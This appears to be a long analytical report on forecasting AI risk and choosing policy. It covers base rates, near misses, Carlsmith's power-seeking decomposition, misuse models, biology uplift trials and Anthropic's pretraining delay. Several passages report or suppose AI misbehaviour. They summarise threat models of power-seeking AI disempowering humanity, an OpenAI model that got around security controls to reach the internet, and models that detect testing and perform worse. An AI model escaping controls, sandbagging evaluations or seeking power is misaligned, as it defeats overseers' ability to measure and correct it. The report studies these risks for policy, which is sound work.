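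In July, the institute announced that the best AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its own test, ForecastBench. *The Copier Line* notes, however, that for some of the questions entrants can see the current price on a prediction market, which is itself a forecast by many people. Of 527 entrants, 442 did worse than the price they saw, and none demonstrably did better. Most questions about an unprecedented technology have no busy market to copy.

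The Metaculus questions were also short-range. Typical examples from the spring were how many cars Tesla would deliver that quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by mid-March. Equal skill at these is good evidence that an analyst can use AI for the many small questions that feed into a threat assessment, at much lower cost than a team of professionals. It provides little evidence about skill at forecasting decades ahead, where nobody has a track record.

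AI forecasters may also share the professionals' blind spot. Metaculus tells its own bots in their prompt that good forecasters "put extra weight on the status quo outcome", which is sound advice for most questions but bad advice when the outcome would break with the past. Adding more bots doesn't necessarily help. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, much worse than the team of ten, because the weak bots made the combined forecast worse.

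### When to abandon a base rate

A base rate is useful only while new cases arise in the same way as the past ones. The record of the Millennium problems showed how often human mathematicians solve them. It stopped being a good guide when AI systems became able to make many attempts at them with some chance of success. An analyst needs to notice such a change early, without dropping the base rate every time someone announces a breakthrough.

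The best sign that a change has happened is an event that would be likely if it had and very unlikely if it had not. Suppose an analyst in 2025 thought there was a 10 per cent chance that AI would soon do original research in mathematics at the highest level. (The probabilities here are invented.) If an Olympiad gold medal was 90 per cent likely in that case and 45 per cent likely otherwise, the medal should have raised the analyst's estimate only to 18 per cent. Suppose also that AI solving a well-known problem that had defeated mathematicians for decades was 80 per cent likely in that case and 5 per cent likely otherwise. That event would raise the estimate from 10 per cent to 64 per cent.

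The analyst can then average the two views, weighting each by its probability. For example, a Millennium Prize problem might have an 80 per cent chance of being solved within five years with the new kind of AI and a 19 per cent chance without it. If the analyst gives the first case a probability of 64 per cent, the forecast is 0.64 × 80 + 0.36 × 19, or about 58 per cent.

By this standard, relying mostly on the base rate was defensible in the summer of 2025, when AI had won Olympiad gold but could solve fewer than 10 per cent of the hardest problems on FrontierMath, a test written by research mathematicians. It was no longer defensible a year later. By September 2026, according to Smithsonian Magazine, AI had solved a problem that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946, and Alpöge had used it to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, another old problem. A warning specific to the Riemann hypothesis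 came on 6 October, before the full proof, when OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker result that mathematicians regarded as a stepping stone (Hindustan Times, *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, 2026).

Forecasters should choose in advance what would count as a sign that a trend is about to change, because almost any past event can look like a warning afterwards. The climate forecasts show what can go wrong when they don't. For renewable hydrogen, a large plant selling it at close to the predicted price would have been a suitable sign. Until then, forecasters had little reason to expect the cost to fall much faster than before.

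A suitable sign that AI will enable amateurs to make biological weapons would be a controlled trial in which novices with AI complete laboratory work that unaided novices cannot. The trial of mid-2025 models found no significant difference. A government would probably learn more from repeating it with late-2026 models than from another survey of experts.

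## How to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened

### What an empty record shows

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, so the base rate over those 81 years is zero, yet hardly anyone believes the risk is zero. In the eighteenth century, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule that gives an estimate above zero in such cases. If something has happened s times in n trials, *Laplace's rule* puts its chance in the next trial at (s + 1)/(n + 2). The rule assumes that every level of risk from 0 to 100 per cent was equally plausible before anyone looked at the record. For 81 years without nuclear use, it gives 1/83, or about 1.2 per cent a year.

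Another calculation gives the highest yearly risk that would not make the record very surprising. If the risk is p each year, the chance of 81 years in a row without a catastrophe is (1 − p)⁸¹. This chance falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3.6 per cent, a value statisticians call the 95 per cent upper bound.

| Yearly risk | Chance of 81 quiet years |
| --- | --- |
| 0.01% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 92% |
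| 1% | 44% |
| 2% | 19% |
| 3.6% | 5% |

A record of 81 years without a catastrophe is good evidence against a high constant risk. If the risk were 10 per cent a year, the chance of such a record would be about 1 in 5,000. But the record favours a yearly risk of 0.01 per cent over one of 1 per cent by only about two to one, so anyone who is confident that the risk is tiny needs other reasons.

The result also depends on when the count begins. Starting after Nagasaki leaves out 1945, the only year in which anyone used nuclear weapons in war. If we include it, there is one such year in 82, and Laplace's rule gives 2/84, or about 2.4 per cent.

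For AI the starting date matters far more. Suppose we want the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills at least a million people. We could count the years without one from 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College gave the field its name, or from late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Under Laplace's assumption, after n years without a catastrophe, the chance of at least one in the next m years is m/(n + m + 1).

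| Record | Quiet years | Next year | Next ten years | Upper bound per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear use in war | 81 | 1.2% | 11% | 3.6% |
| AI, from 1956 | 70 | 1.4% | 12% | 4.2% |
| AI, from late 2022 | 4 | 17% | 67% | 53% |

The 17 per cent reflects the shortness of the record, not anything about AI. Laplace's rule gives the same figure for any four-year-old invention that has not yet killed a million people, however harmless it is. Neither starting date is satisfactory. The programs of 1956 could not have killed a million people, so most of the 70 years are irrelevant, and the models of 2022 could do much less than those of 2026. Choosing a starting date means choosing a reference class, and when the class contains no events, the estimate depends almost entirely on that choice.

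### What only survivors can observe

Extinction poses a further problem, because nobody would be left to record it. Imagine 1,000 inhabited planets with an extinction risk of 0.1 per cent a year and another 1,000 with a risk of 5 per cent. After 81 years, about 922 of the safer planets and 16 of the more dangerous ones are still inhabited. The history books on all 938 planets record no such extinction, whether the risk was high or low.

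This is an *observer selection effect*: people can only observe a history in which they exist. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom warned in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that it can make people underestimate the risk of disasters that would have prevented their existence. Philosophers disagree about how much the effect should change an estimate. An inhabitant who thinks she is equally likely to be any of the survivors should favour the safer kind of planet by nearly 60 to 1. If she instead takes her survival as given, she was certain to see a clean record on either kind of planet, so the record gives her no evidence about which kind she is on.

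This problem affects the nuclear record much less, because most possible uses of a nuclear weapon would leave witnesses, as Hiroshima did. It seriously weakens the argument that AI is unlikely to wipe out humanity because it has not done so yet. An analyst can partly avoid the problem by studying events that leave survivors to describe them. Astronomers can also estimate how often large asteroids strike by counting craters on the Moon, because that record does not depend on people having survived the impacts.

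### Near misses

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the North American air defence command, showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, without the president on board. Officers checked satellite and radar data, found no missiles and decided within minutes that the alarm was false. Data simulating an attack had got into the live warning system. The following June, a faulty computer chip caused more false warnings.

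In January 1961, an American B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell from it. Parker Jones, a government weapons engineer who reviewed the accident in 1969, concluded that one low-voltage switch had prevented a nuclear explosion.

The political scientist Scott Sagan studied nuclear near misses in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and found that safety measures sometimes created new dangers and that military organisations often explained away mistakes instead of learning from them. Benoît Pelopidas, in *The Unbearable Lightness of Luck* (2017), argues that some crises ended well for reasons outside anyone's control, and that crediting good management afterwards makes governments overconfident. For example, when Kennedy decided not to invade Cuba in October 1962, he avoided a danger he did not fully understand, because American officials did not know that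 Soviet troops there already had nuclear warheads for battlefield use.

Sceptics reply that in a near miss, something also prevented the disaster. Bruno Tertrais reviewed the close calls since 1945 in *"On the Brink"—Really?* (2017) and credited prudence and effective safeguards rather than luck. Gavin points out in *How Dangerous?* (2020) that alarm about nuclear weapons has continued although the danger of a global nuclear war has fallen enormously. Neither the collapse of the Soviet Union nor the rise of terrorist groups led to a nuclear explosion, though he allows that costly American policies may be why. But in *Nuclear Weapons and American Grand Strategy*, he calls the documents from the Cold War's worst crises frightening and notes that there could have been no Cuban missile crisis without nuclear weapons.

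The two sides disagree about how likely each incident was to end in a nuclear explosion. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there were ten incidents as serious as these in 81 years. If each had a 1 in 20 chance of ending in an explosion, together they added a risk of about 0.6 per cent a year. If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance, they added about 0.01 per cent. That all ten ended harmlessly does little to settle the disagreement, because this would happen 60 per cent of the time even at 1 in 20.

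To do better, an analyst has to ask what else would have had to go wrong in each incident. In 1979 the officers could check several independent sensors, and a president would still have had to order a launch. At Goldsboro, if Jones was right, only one more switch had to fail for the bomb to explode. The sceptics' explanation therefore fits the 1979 false alarm quite well. Goldsboro is much better evidence for luck, but for luck in avoiding an accidental explosion rather than a war.

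### Multiplying the steps to disaster

If a catastrophe has never happened and there have been few near misses, an analyst can split the path to it into steps, estimate the probability of each step given the earlier ones, and multiply. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, experts and superforecasters directly estimated the chance of extinction from AI, and the experts' median was eight times the superforecasters'. Splitting the question into steps can show which step causes a disagreement like that.

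The best-known example for AI is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher who then worked at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He estimated the chance that, by 2070, AI systems will gain power over people in ways nobody intended and cause an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. The systems would seek power because it would help them pursue almost any goal. *AI probability trees* lists all six of his percentages, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

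| Step | Carlsmith, 2021 | Ten points higher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People can build AI that plans, understands power and beats the best humans at important tasks | 65% | 75% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 50% |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 75% |
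| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 50% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% |
| All six | 5% | 13% |

Raising each step by ten percentage points, capped at 100 per cent, multiplies the total by about two and a half, while lowering each by ten points reduces it to 1.6 per cent. The higher total is about eight times the lower, yet few people could explain why they believe 65 per cent and not 75 at any single step. Carlsmith called his estimate highly unstable, and in May 2022 he reported that it had risen above 10 per cent.

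Multiplying the percentages is correct only if each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose someone thinks there is an even chance that AI systems will turn out to be very hard to control. If they are, the fourth step, a trillion dollars of damage, has a 90 per cent chance and the fifth has a 70 per cent chance. If they are not, the chances are 40 and 10 per cent. The averages are 65 and 40 per cent, the same as Carlsmith's figures, and their product is 26 per cent. But the chance of both steps happening is 63 per cent in the first case and 4 per cent in the second, which averages to about 34 per cent. The damage would make it more likely that the systems were hard to control, so the estimate for the fifth step should have risen to about 52 per cent. Carlsmith warns that people may not take earlier steps fully into account.

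His second warning is that adding steps tends to lower the final estimate, because people hesitate to call anything nearly certain. Someone who gives 90 per cent to each of ten things that are in fact certain ends up with about 35 per cent for all ten together. Using fewer steps carries the opposite risk, because it can hide how many things have to go wrong. Carlsmith therefore also worked through shorter versions of the argument, and versions that estimate humanity's chance of being fine, and tried to keep his answers consistent.

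A third problem is that a disaster can happen in ways the steps leave out. An AI system might seek power even if its makers had no strong incentive to build it and did so out of curiosity. For this reason, Carlsmith accepts that his total is a lower bound, even for catastrophes from power-seeking AI alone. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* tried to cover every route. Assuming that somebody builds artificial general intelligence by 2070, it put the chance of existential catastrophe from losing control of such a system at about 6 per cent, and the chance from all routes connected with such a system at about 12 per cent.

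Eli Lifland, in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, objects to the direction of Carlsmith's argument. Carlsmith lists what must go wrong for catastrophe to occur, but one could also list what must go right before humanity is reliably safe. Any failure on the second list might be enough for disaster, so multiplying the chances of success would tend to make safety look unlikely. An analyst should try both lists. If they give very different estimates of the risk, the result depends heavily on the framing, and neither estimate deserves much confidence.

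### Models of AI misuse

More recent models apply the same method to people who use AI to cause harm, and link some of the steps to tests of what AI can do. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe how to build one:

1. Choose a scenario by naming the attacker, the target and the type of attack.
2. Write the yearly harm as the number of attackers × attempts by each × chance of success × damage per success, and split the chance of success into steps.
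3. Estimate each quantity for attackers who do not use AI.
4. Find tests of AI that are relevant to each quantity.
5. Ask experts how the quantities would change if attackers had an AI model that could pass those tests.
6. Combine the answers by drawing thousands of random values from the experts' ranges, which gives a spread of possible totals.

Dividing an estimate into finer steps makes each step easier to match to a test. But the steps can leave out routes that an expert would have allowed for in a single overall judgement, and experts who estimate individual steps may be imagining different attacks.

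The same organisation, SaferAI, applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) found that the AI available in autumn 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of them. Nine human experts estimated the effect for one scenario, a ransomware attack on smaller businesses, and language models acting as experts estimated it for the rest. In the scenario both groups assessed, the language models' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the humans' on average, but some of their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. The humans predicted a much larger increase in total risk, sometimes more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

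*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) bases part of its risk estimate on a measurement. Testers gave AI models a simulated company network that took 32 steps to break into completely. Claude Opus 4.6 never finished in ten attempts, GPT-5.5 finished twice and Claude Mythos Preview six times. These results replace a guess about whether AI can carry out a long attack by itself with an observation, though one made in a simulation. The rest of the calculation is much less certain. It estimates that making such models publicly available would cause about $68 billion in extra damage a year. That figure starts from an estimate of $500 billion for all cybercrime, which could be anywhere between $100 billion and $1 trillion, and assumes that AI gives defenders no help.

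Cybercrime is common enough to reveal errors in such a model. If the model predicts that damage will rise tenfold and damage stays flat, it is wrong. Nobody can check a model of biological weapons this way because, as Anterola and colleagues point out, there have been effectively no sophisticated modern attacks. They decline to give a total and treat the probability of each step as expert opinion.

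Breaking an attack into steps can still show which facts matter. If an attack needs three steps, with chances of success of 20, 5 and 10 per cent, it succeeds one time in a thousand. AI that made the first step certain would raise this to five in a thousand, and could raise it further only by helping with the other two. If the first step is mostly a matter of knowledge and the others need skilled hands, a model that answers every question perfectly may add less risk than its test scores suggest. But a step is more likely to succeed if the attacker can try several ways of completing it. With three independent ways, each with a 10 per cent chance, at least one works 27 per cent of the time.

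### A trial with 153 novices

Researchers can test whether AI helps beginners with the practical steps. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week trial in the summer of 2025 with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters off, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. They told participants only the goal of each task, so participants had to find their own methods and choose their own materials.

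The five tasks modelled the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus common in gene therapy. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed all three, compared with five without it (6.6 per cent).

The trial had too few successes to establish much about its main measure. The result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter or raising it more than two and a half times. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they found, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of producing a statistically significant result if AI truly doubled the odds of success. The trial is therefore good evidence that the models of 2025 did not turn most beginners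 into competent virologists within eight weeks, but weak evidence that they did not help.

Other results suggest that AI helped a little. In the AI group, 69 per cent grew cells successfully, against 55 per cent in the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate stages. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because someone who fails an early stage also misses the later ones.

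The models often gave wrong DNA sequences, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Beginners may learn cell handling better by watching someone than by reading instructions. Some participants also made limited use of the models, and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture for analysis.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a very different result for tasks done on a computer. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and they beat experts without AI on three of four tests. The models alone often did better than novices using them. Averaging the two studies would be a mistake. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against comparing such estimates directly and recommends measuring planning, physical work and recovery from failure separately.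 In a model with several steps, the computer study provides evidence about knowledge and planning, and the laboratory trial provides evidence about hands-on work. Neither covers obtaining dangerous material or setting up a laboratory in secret.

Since the laboratory trial, AI models have gained knowledge and can do more of the work themselves. *ABC-Bench* (2026) reports that leading models match or exceed experts at tasks combining biology and software, and that one wrote instructions that a laboratory robot used to assemble DNA. If robots take over work that needed skilled hands, the step whose difficulty protected the public in 2025 may become easier. People have also had another year to learn how to get good answers from AI.

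*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial of whether a new model, Beam, helped novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus more than an existing model, Kimi K3, did. The trial involved no laboratory work and found no statistically significant difference between the models. The report nevertheless concludes that neither model gives novices material help. Comparing two models can show whether releasing one adds to the danger from the other, but showing that neither helps would require a group working without AI and far more participants.

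A new laboratory trial would have to be larger than the first. If 6.6 per cent of people succeed without AI, then by the standard formula the trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. Researchers would need fewer people if they made partial progress the main measure from the start. They would also have to check that the models were performing at full ability, because Anterola and colleagues note that recent models increasingly detect when they are being tested and may perform worse as a result.

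## How to combine the methods in a policy judgement

Each method has done well on some parts of a threat judgement and badly on others, so it makes little sense to pick one overall winner. An analyst can combine them as follows:

1. Split the threat into the four questions about capability, behaviour, harm and the effect of a policy.
2. Give each question to the methods with the best record on it.
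3. Have different people apply the methods without seeing one another's answers.
4. Write down where the answers differ, and trace each difference to a fact, an assumption or a value.
5. Choose a policy, and list in advance the observations that would change it.

| Question | Start with | Then add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How capable, and when? | Extending a trend a few years ahead | The median of a group of forecasters |
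| How will firms and governments act? | Role-play, and structured analogies where close cases exist | Specialists on the actors' motives, and a game to check incentives |
| How much harm? | A path to disaster split into steps | Trials of single steps, near misses and base rates |
| What would a policy change? | The answers above, worked out again with the policy in place | The history of similar policies |

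People should work separately because a historian who has heard that superintelligence is due in 2028 may start looking for precedents that fit. Tracing the disagreements between them also shows how to settle each one. More research can settle a disagreement about a fact, but politicians have to settle one about how much risk is acceptable. The procedure as a whole has no track record, and the evidence is weakest for its last row.

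### Pooling the estimates

Suppose one team puts the chance of a catastrophe at 2 per cent and another puts it at 20 per cent. The arithmetic mean is 11 per cent. Another way to combine the estimates is to take the geometric mean of their *odds*, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The teams' odds are 1/49 and 1/4, so the geometric mean is √(1/49 × 1/4) = 1/14, which corresponds to a probability of 1/15, or about 7 per cent.

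The arithmetic mean is right if one of the two teams has the correct model and each is equally likely to have it. The geometric mean has the advantage of giving the same result whether new evidence arrives before or after pooling. If both teams learn something that is five times as likely when a catastrophe is coming as when one is not, the geometric mean is 26 per cent either way. The arithmetic mean is 32 per cent if the teams update first and 38 per cent if they pool first. These two figures differ because the evidence should also increase trust in the more worried team, but a fixed equal weighting doesn't allow for that.

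But the geometric mean gives a lot of weight to extremely confident estimates. If the first team had estimated 0.01 per cent, the pooled figure would be 0.5 per cent, against 10 per cent for the arithmetic mean. If any team estimated zero, the pooled figure would be zero, whatever the other teams estimated.

Both rules also discard the reasons behind the estimates. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor discuss why it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and that of *AI 2027*. If one camp expects AI to transform the world by 2030 and the other expects this to take until 2070, averaging gives 2050, which neither expects. The first camp could consider a policy designed for 2050 too late, and the second could consider it pointless.

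### Robust decision making

In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND described *robust decision making*, their method for choosing a policy without first agreeing on the probabilities. Analysts run each policy through many plausible futures, find the conditions under which it fails, revise it and try again. They look for a policy that does tolerably in all the futures, even if it is not the best in any of them.

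Here is an example with invented losses, where a higher number is worse. In the fast future, AI soon automates AI research and progress accelerates. In the slow future, AI spreads over decades.

| Policy | Loss if fast | Loss if slow | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carry on | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| Pause now | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| Prepare, and pause if a test gives warning | 50 | 5 | 10 |

*Regret* is how much worse a policy does in a given future than the best policy for that future. Carrying on in the fast future loses 100 when pausing would have lost 40, so its regret is 60. The triggered pause is not the best choice in any future, but its largest regret is far smaller than any other policy's.

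One objection is that the result depends on which futures the analysts include. RAND has modelled a *decisive economic advantage*, in which an early lead in AI compounds until rivals can't catch up. Suppose we add a future in which pausing gives a rival such a lead, and the loss is 90 if we pause and 20 if we carry on. The largest regret from pausing then rises to 70, which makes it a worse choice than carrying on. Anyone who can add a bad enough future can get a policy rejected this way, however unlikely that future is.

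Analysts can limit this problem by bringing probabilities back at the end and asking how likely a future must be before it changes the choice. With the original two futures, carrying on has the lowest expected loss if the chance of the fast one is below about 9 per cent, pausing now does if it is above about 71 per cent, and the triggered pause does in between. If the two teams' estimates of 2 and 20 per cent were for the fast future, the triggered pause would be best at their arithmetic mean and carrying on would be best at their geometric mean. But at either mean, the expected losses of these two policies differ by less than 1.5 points, while in the fast future carrying on loses twice as much as the triggered pause. A government that could not survive the larger loss should not let its policy depend on which mean it uses.

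### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's *pretraining*, the long first stage of learning from a huge body of data, from November until at least January. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes him as saying that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment (how well its behaviour matches what people intend). UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others. Smaller research projects continued. Amodei said he would extend the delay if the security work was not good enough by January.

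In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or inserting genes from tumour viruses. The moratorium ended seven months later, when the Asilomar meeting replaced it with rules that required stronger containment for riskier experiments. The US government issued formal guidelines in 1976 and began to relax them within a few years, as the feared accidents did not happen.

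The moratorium succeeded partly because biologists gain little from an experiment they can't publish, and publishing a forbidden one would have exposed them. An AI company can profit from a training run that nobody outside knows about, and Anthropic acted alone. The precedent therefore gives little reason to expect other companies to join in, but it suggests that a short pause is useful when people have a definite task to finish during it. Such tasks can take longer than planned. In January 2012 leading flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in work on making bird flu more transmissible, and it lasted about a year.

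Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the heads of three rival companies, OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind, backed Amodei after his first essay on slowing down, in September, although President Trump rejected a slowdown. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models that month, after one of them got around security controls to reach the internet. OpenAI said the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and it wants common standards so that careful companies don't fall behind.

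Google may be moving the other way. *AI巨头同日表态* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, cites the Financial Times as saying that DeepMind's new head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, attributes the faster release of Gemini models partly to AI's contribution to its own development. Someone forecasting Google's response should give more weight to what DeepMind's current head is doing than to his predecessor's statement in September.

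Chinese companies are further behind. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the gap at six to seven months, and estimates it would be 13 to 14 months if they could not learn from American work. They train on the outputs of American models and copy methods that American companies have shown to work, so an American slowdown would slow them too.

If the race between AI companies is a prisoner's dilemma, rivals will carry on whatever Anthropic does. If it is a stag hunt, they might slow down too, but only if they believe Anthropic has. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that outsiders have only Anthropic's word for the original date and the new one. The company had disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its share prospectus on 26 October, and a false statement there would carry legal risk, so the delay is probably real. But Anthropic did not make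 the length of the delay depend on what others do, so a rival gains nothing by matching it. Amodei wants a law, which would change the payoffs by penalising companies that carry on.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, postponing pretraining by six weeks delays the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The delay is short because the company's research continues in the meantime. Experiments keep improving the software, so the run that starts in January uses better methods than the November run would have. Existing AI models also keep helping with the research. Lifland thinks the model's estimate of the delay is slightly too low.

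UA.News reports that Amodei accepts that continuing research will make up for some of the delay, but by no means all of it. He and Lifland may partly be measuring different delays. The next model could reach customers several weeks late, while the more advanced systems that Lifland worries about could arrive only days late because they depend on the research as a whole.

A wait that applies to every new model has a larger effect than a one-time wait because it recurs. Anthropic will try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that improves capabilities, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Lifland compares these measures numerically.

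| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14-day wait for each model | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait for each model | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the same model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They say this is because researchers would continue with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. These results don't independently support Lifland's, because an error in the model would affect both. But all these delays are well short of the extra "year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September.

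Another model could lead to different advice. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that AI can't set off an explosion of progress through better software alone. In its model, halving the growth rate of computing power also halves the growth rate of AI's time horizon. If the model is right, a government that wants to slow AI down should limit the growth of computing power, and a delay that leaves this growth unchanged should have little lasting effect. The two models differ on how AI progress works, but neither gives much reason to expect a single six-week delay to slow it for long.

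### Which disagreements affect the decision

Most of the disagreements have little bearing on whether Anthropic should have delayed. Even if the AI Futures Project's model is wrong by a factor of five, the delay gains only about two weeks. This makes it a poor way to slow progress, but its stated purpose was to secure the weights and improve alignment. Whether it achieves that depends mainly on whether the work will be finished before training starts.

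The dispute over China's intentions doesn't affect the decision much either. If American AI made no progress for the full six weeks and Chinese companies weren't slowed at all, a lead of six to seven months would shrink to about five. If the AI Futures Project's model is right, Anthropic would lose much less than six weeks. On this evidence, the delay was a sensible security measure with a modest downside, whether or not AI progress is about to accelerate.

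The same disagreements determine whether to support a longer pause. Lifland thinks that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead, so he wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States seeks a deal with China. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing the lead. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, his reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he thinks companies can build it safely.

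Only the first reason depends on China. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. If Amodei would, he and Lifland disagree mostly about whether a deal is possible, and specialists on the Chinese government can help settle that. If he wouldn't, they disagree about benefits or about how hard the technical problem is, and knowing more about China won't settle that.

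Anthropic's critics and supporters could also agree now on what would change their minds. An independent evaluator inside the company could confirm in January that the promised security work was complete. If Anthropic began training without finishing it, the case for the delay would look much weaker. If a rival used the six weeks to start a much larger run, the case for a law rather than voluntary delays would be stronger.

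### What the two camps both support

In July 2025, several people from the two main camps spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find hardly any. Narayanan, Kapoor and three of the *AI 2027* forecasters then published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with Nicholas Carlini, who had brought the group together.

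The forecasters still disagreed with Narayanan and Kapoor about what limits progress. The forecasters expected progress to accelerate sharply once AI automated AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that a system as capable as the best people at virtually everything would have to learn from the real world, which would limit the pace. The two researchers also put more trust in controls outside the model, while the forecasters expected these to fail against AI much more capable than people.

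But they agreed on a fairly long list of policies:

- Companies should have to disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors should check the systems during and after training.
- Governments should protect whistleblowers and hire people who can follow the technology.
- Nobody should give current AI systems autonomous control of critical systems.
- Companies should not be able to hide a rapid jump in capabilities from the public.
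- AI should generally spread through the economy, partly because defenders can use it too.

These policies come close to meeting the standard of robust decision making because they are useful in the future each camp expects. Audits, for example, would reveal any acceleration and would catch ordinary faults even without one.

The agreement is weaker evidence about the technology, because people with opposite views can share a mistaken assumption. Both camps thought AI would probably still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. If mathematics counts as science, this forecast proved wrong within about a year, when OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem largely on their own.

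The camps disagree when a policy has serious drawbacks in one of the two futures. The AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), while Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience to restrictions.

The burden of some restrictions depends on how the technology develops. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests letting companies use an AI model for AI research only if it finished training at least, say, nine months earlier. If AI makes little difference to research, using an older model barely slows companies down. The rule slows progress a lot if AI is accelerating research rapidly, because nine months is then a large gap. Sceptics of rapid self-improvement might therefore accept the rule, since they would expect it to have little effect.

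The same proposal would require companies to use at least 70 per cent of their computing power to serve customers and 25 per cent for safety research that they publish. This should appeal to people who want AI to spread, because the rule would make more AI available to hospitals and firms. It would have a serious drawback in the slow future, though, since at most 5 per cent would remain for improving the models.

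### Commitments triggered by test results

The triggered pause in the example above did well because it cost little unless a warning came. *Coordinated Pausing* describes a version for AI companies:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. A developer whose model fails pauses certain research.
3. Other developers learn of the result and pause related work.
4. Researchers study the capability, and developers put safeguards in place.
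5. Developers resume only when they meet agreed conditions.

Under the third step, a developer that finds a danger doesn't have to stop alone, which deals with the race between developers. But the step also gives developers a reason not to look too hard for danger, unless someone else runs the tests.

IFP, an American think tank, instead proposes that if automated AI research passes a set threshold, companies should have incentives to move computing power and staff into spreading existing AI, making models safer or helping society withstand attacks. This costs less than leaving chips idle, so a government may be more willing to do it.

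All such schemes need a good measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested limits based partly on *perplexity*, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely next words. Lower values usually mean a more capable model. Developers would agree not to go below a certain value until they had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

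In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think that such a limit would help, but that companies could game it. For example, a company could train a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would predict ordinary text badly and so appear to stay within the limit. Pachocki himself notes that perplexity doesn't capture improvements made after pretraining and is hard to compare between companies.

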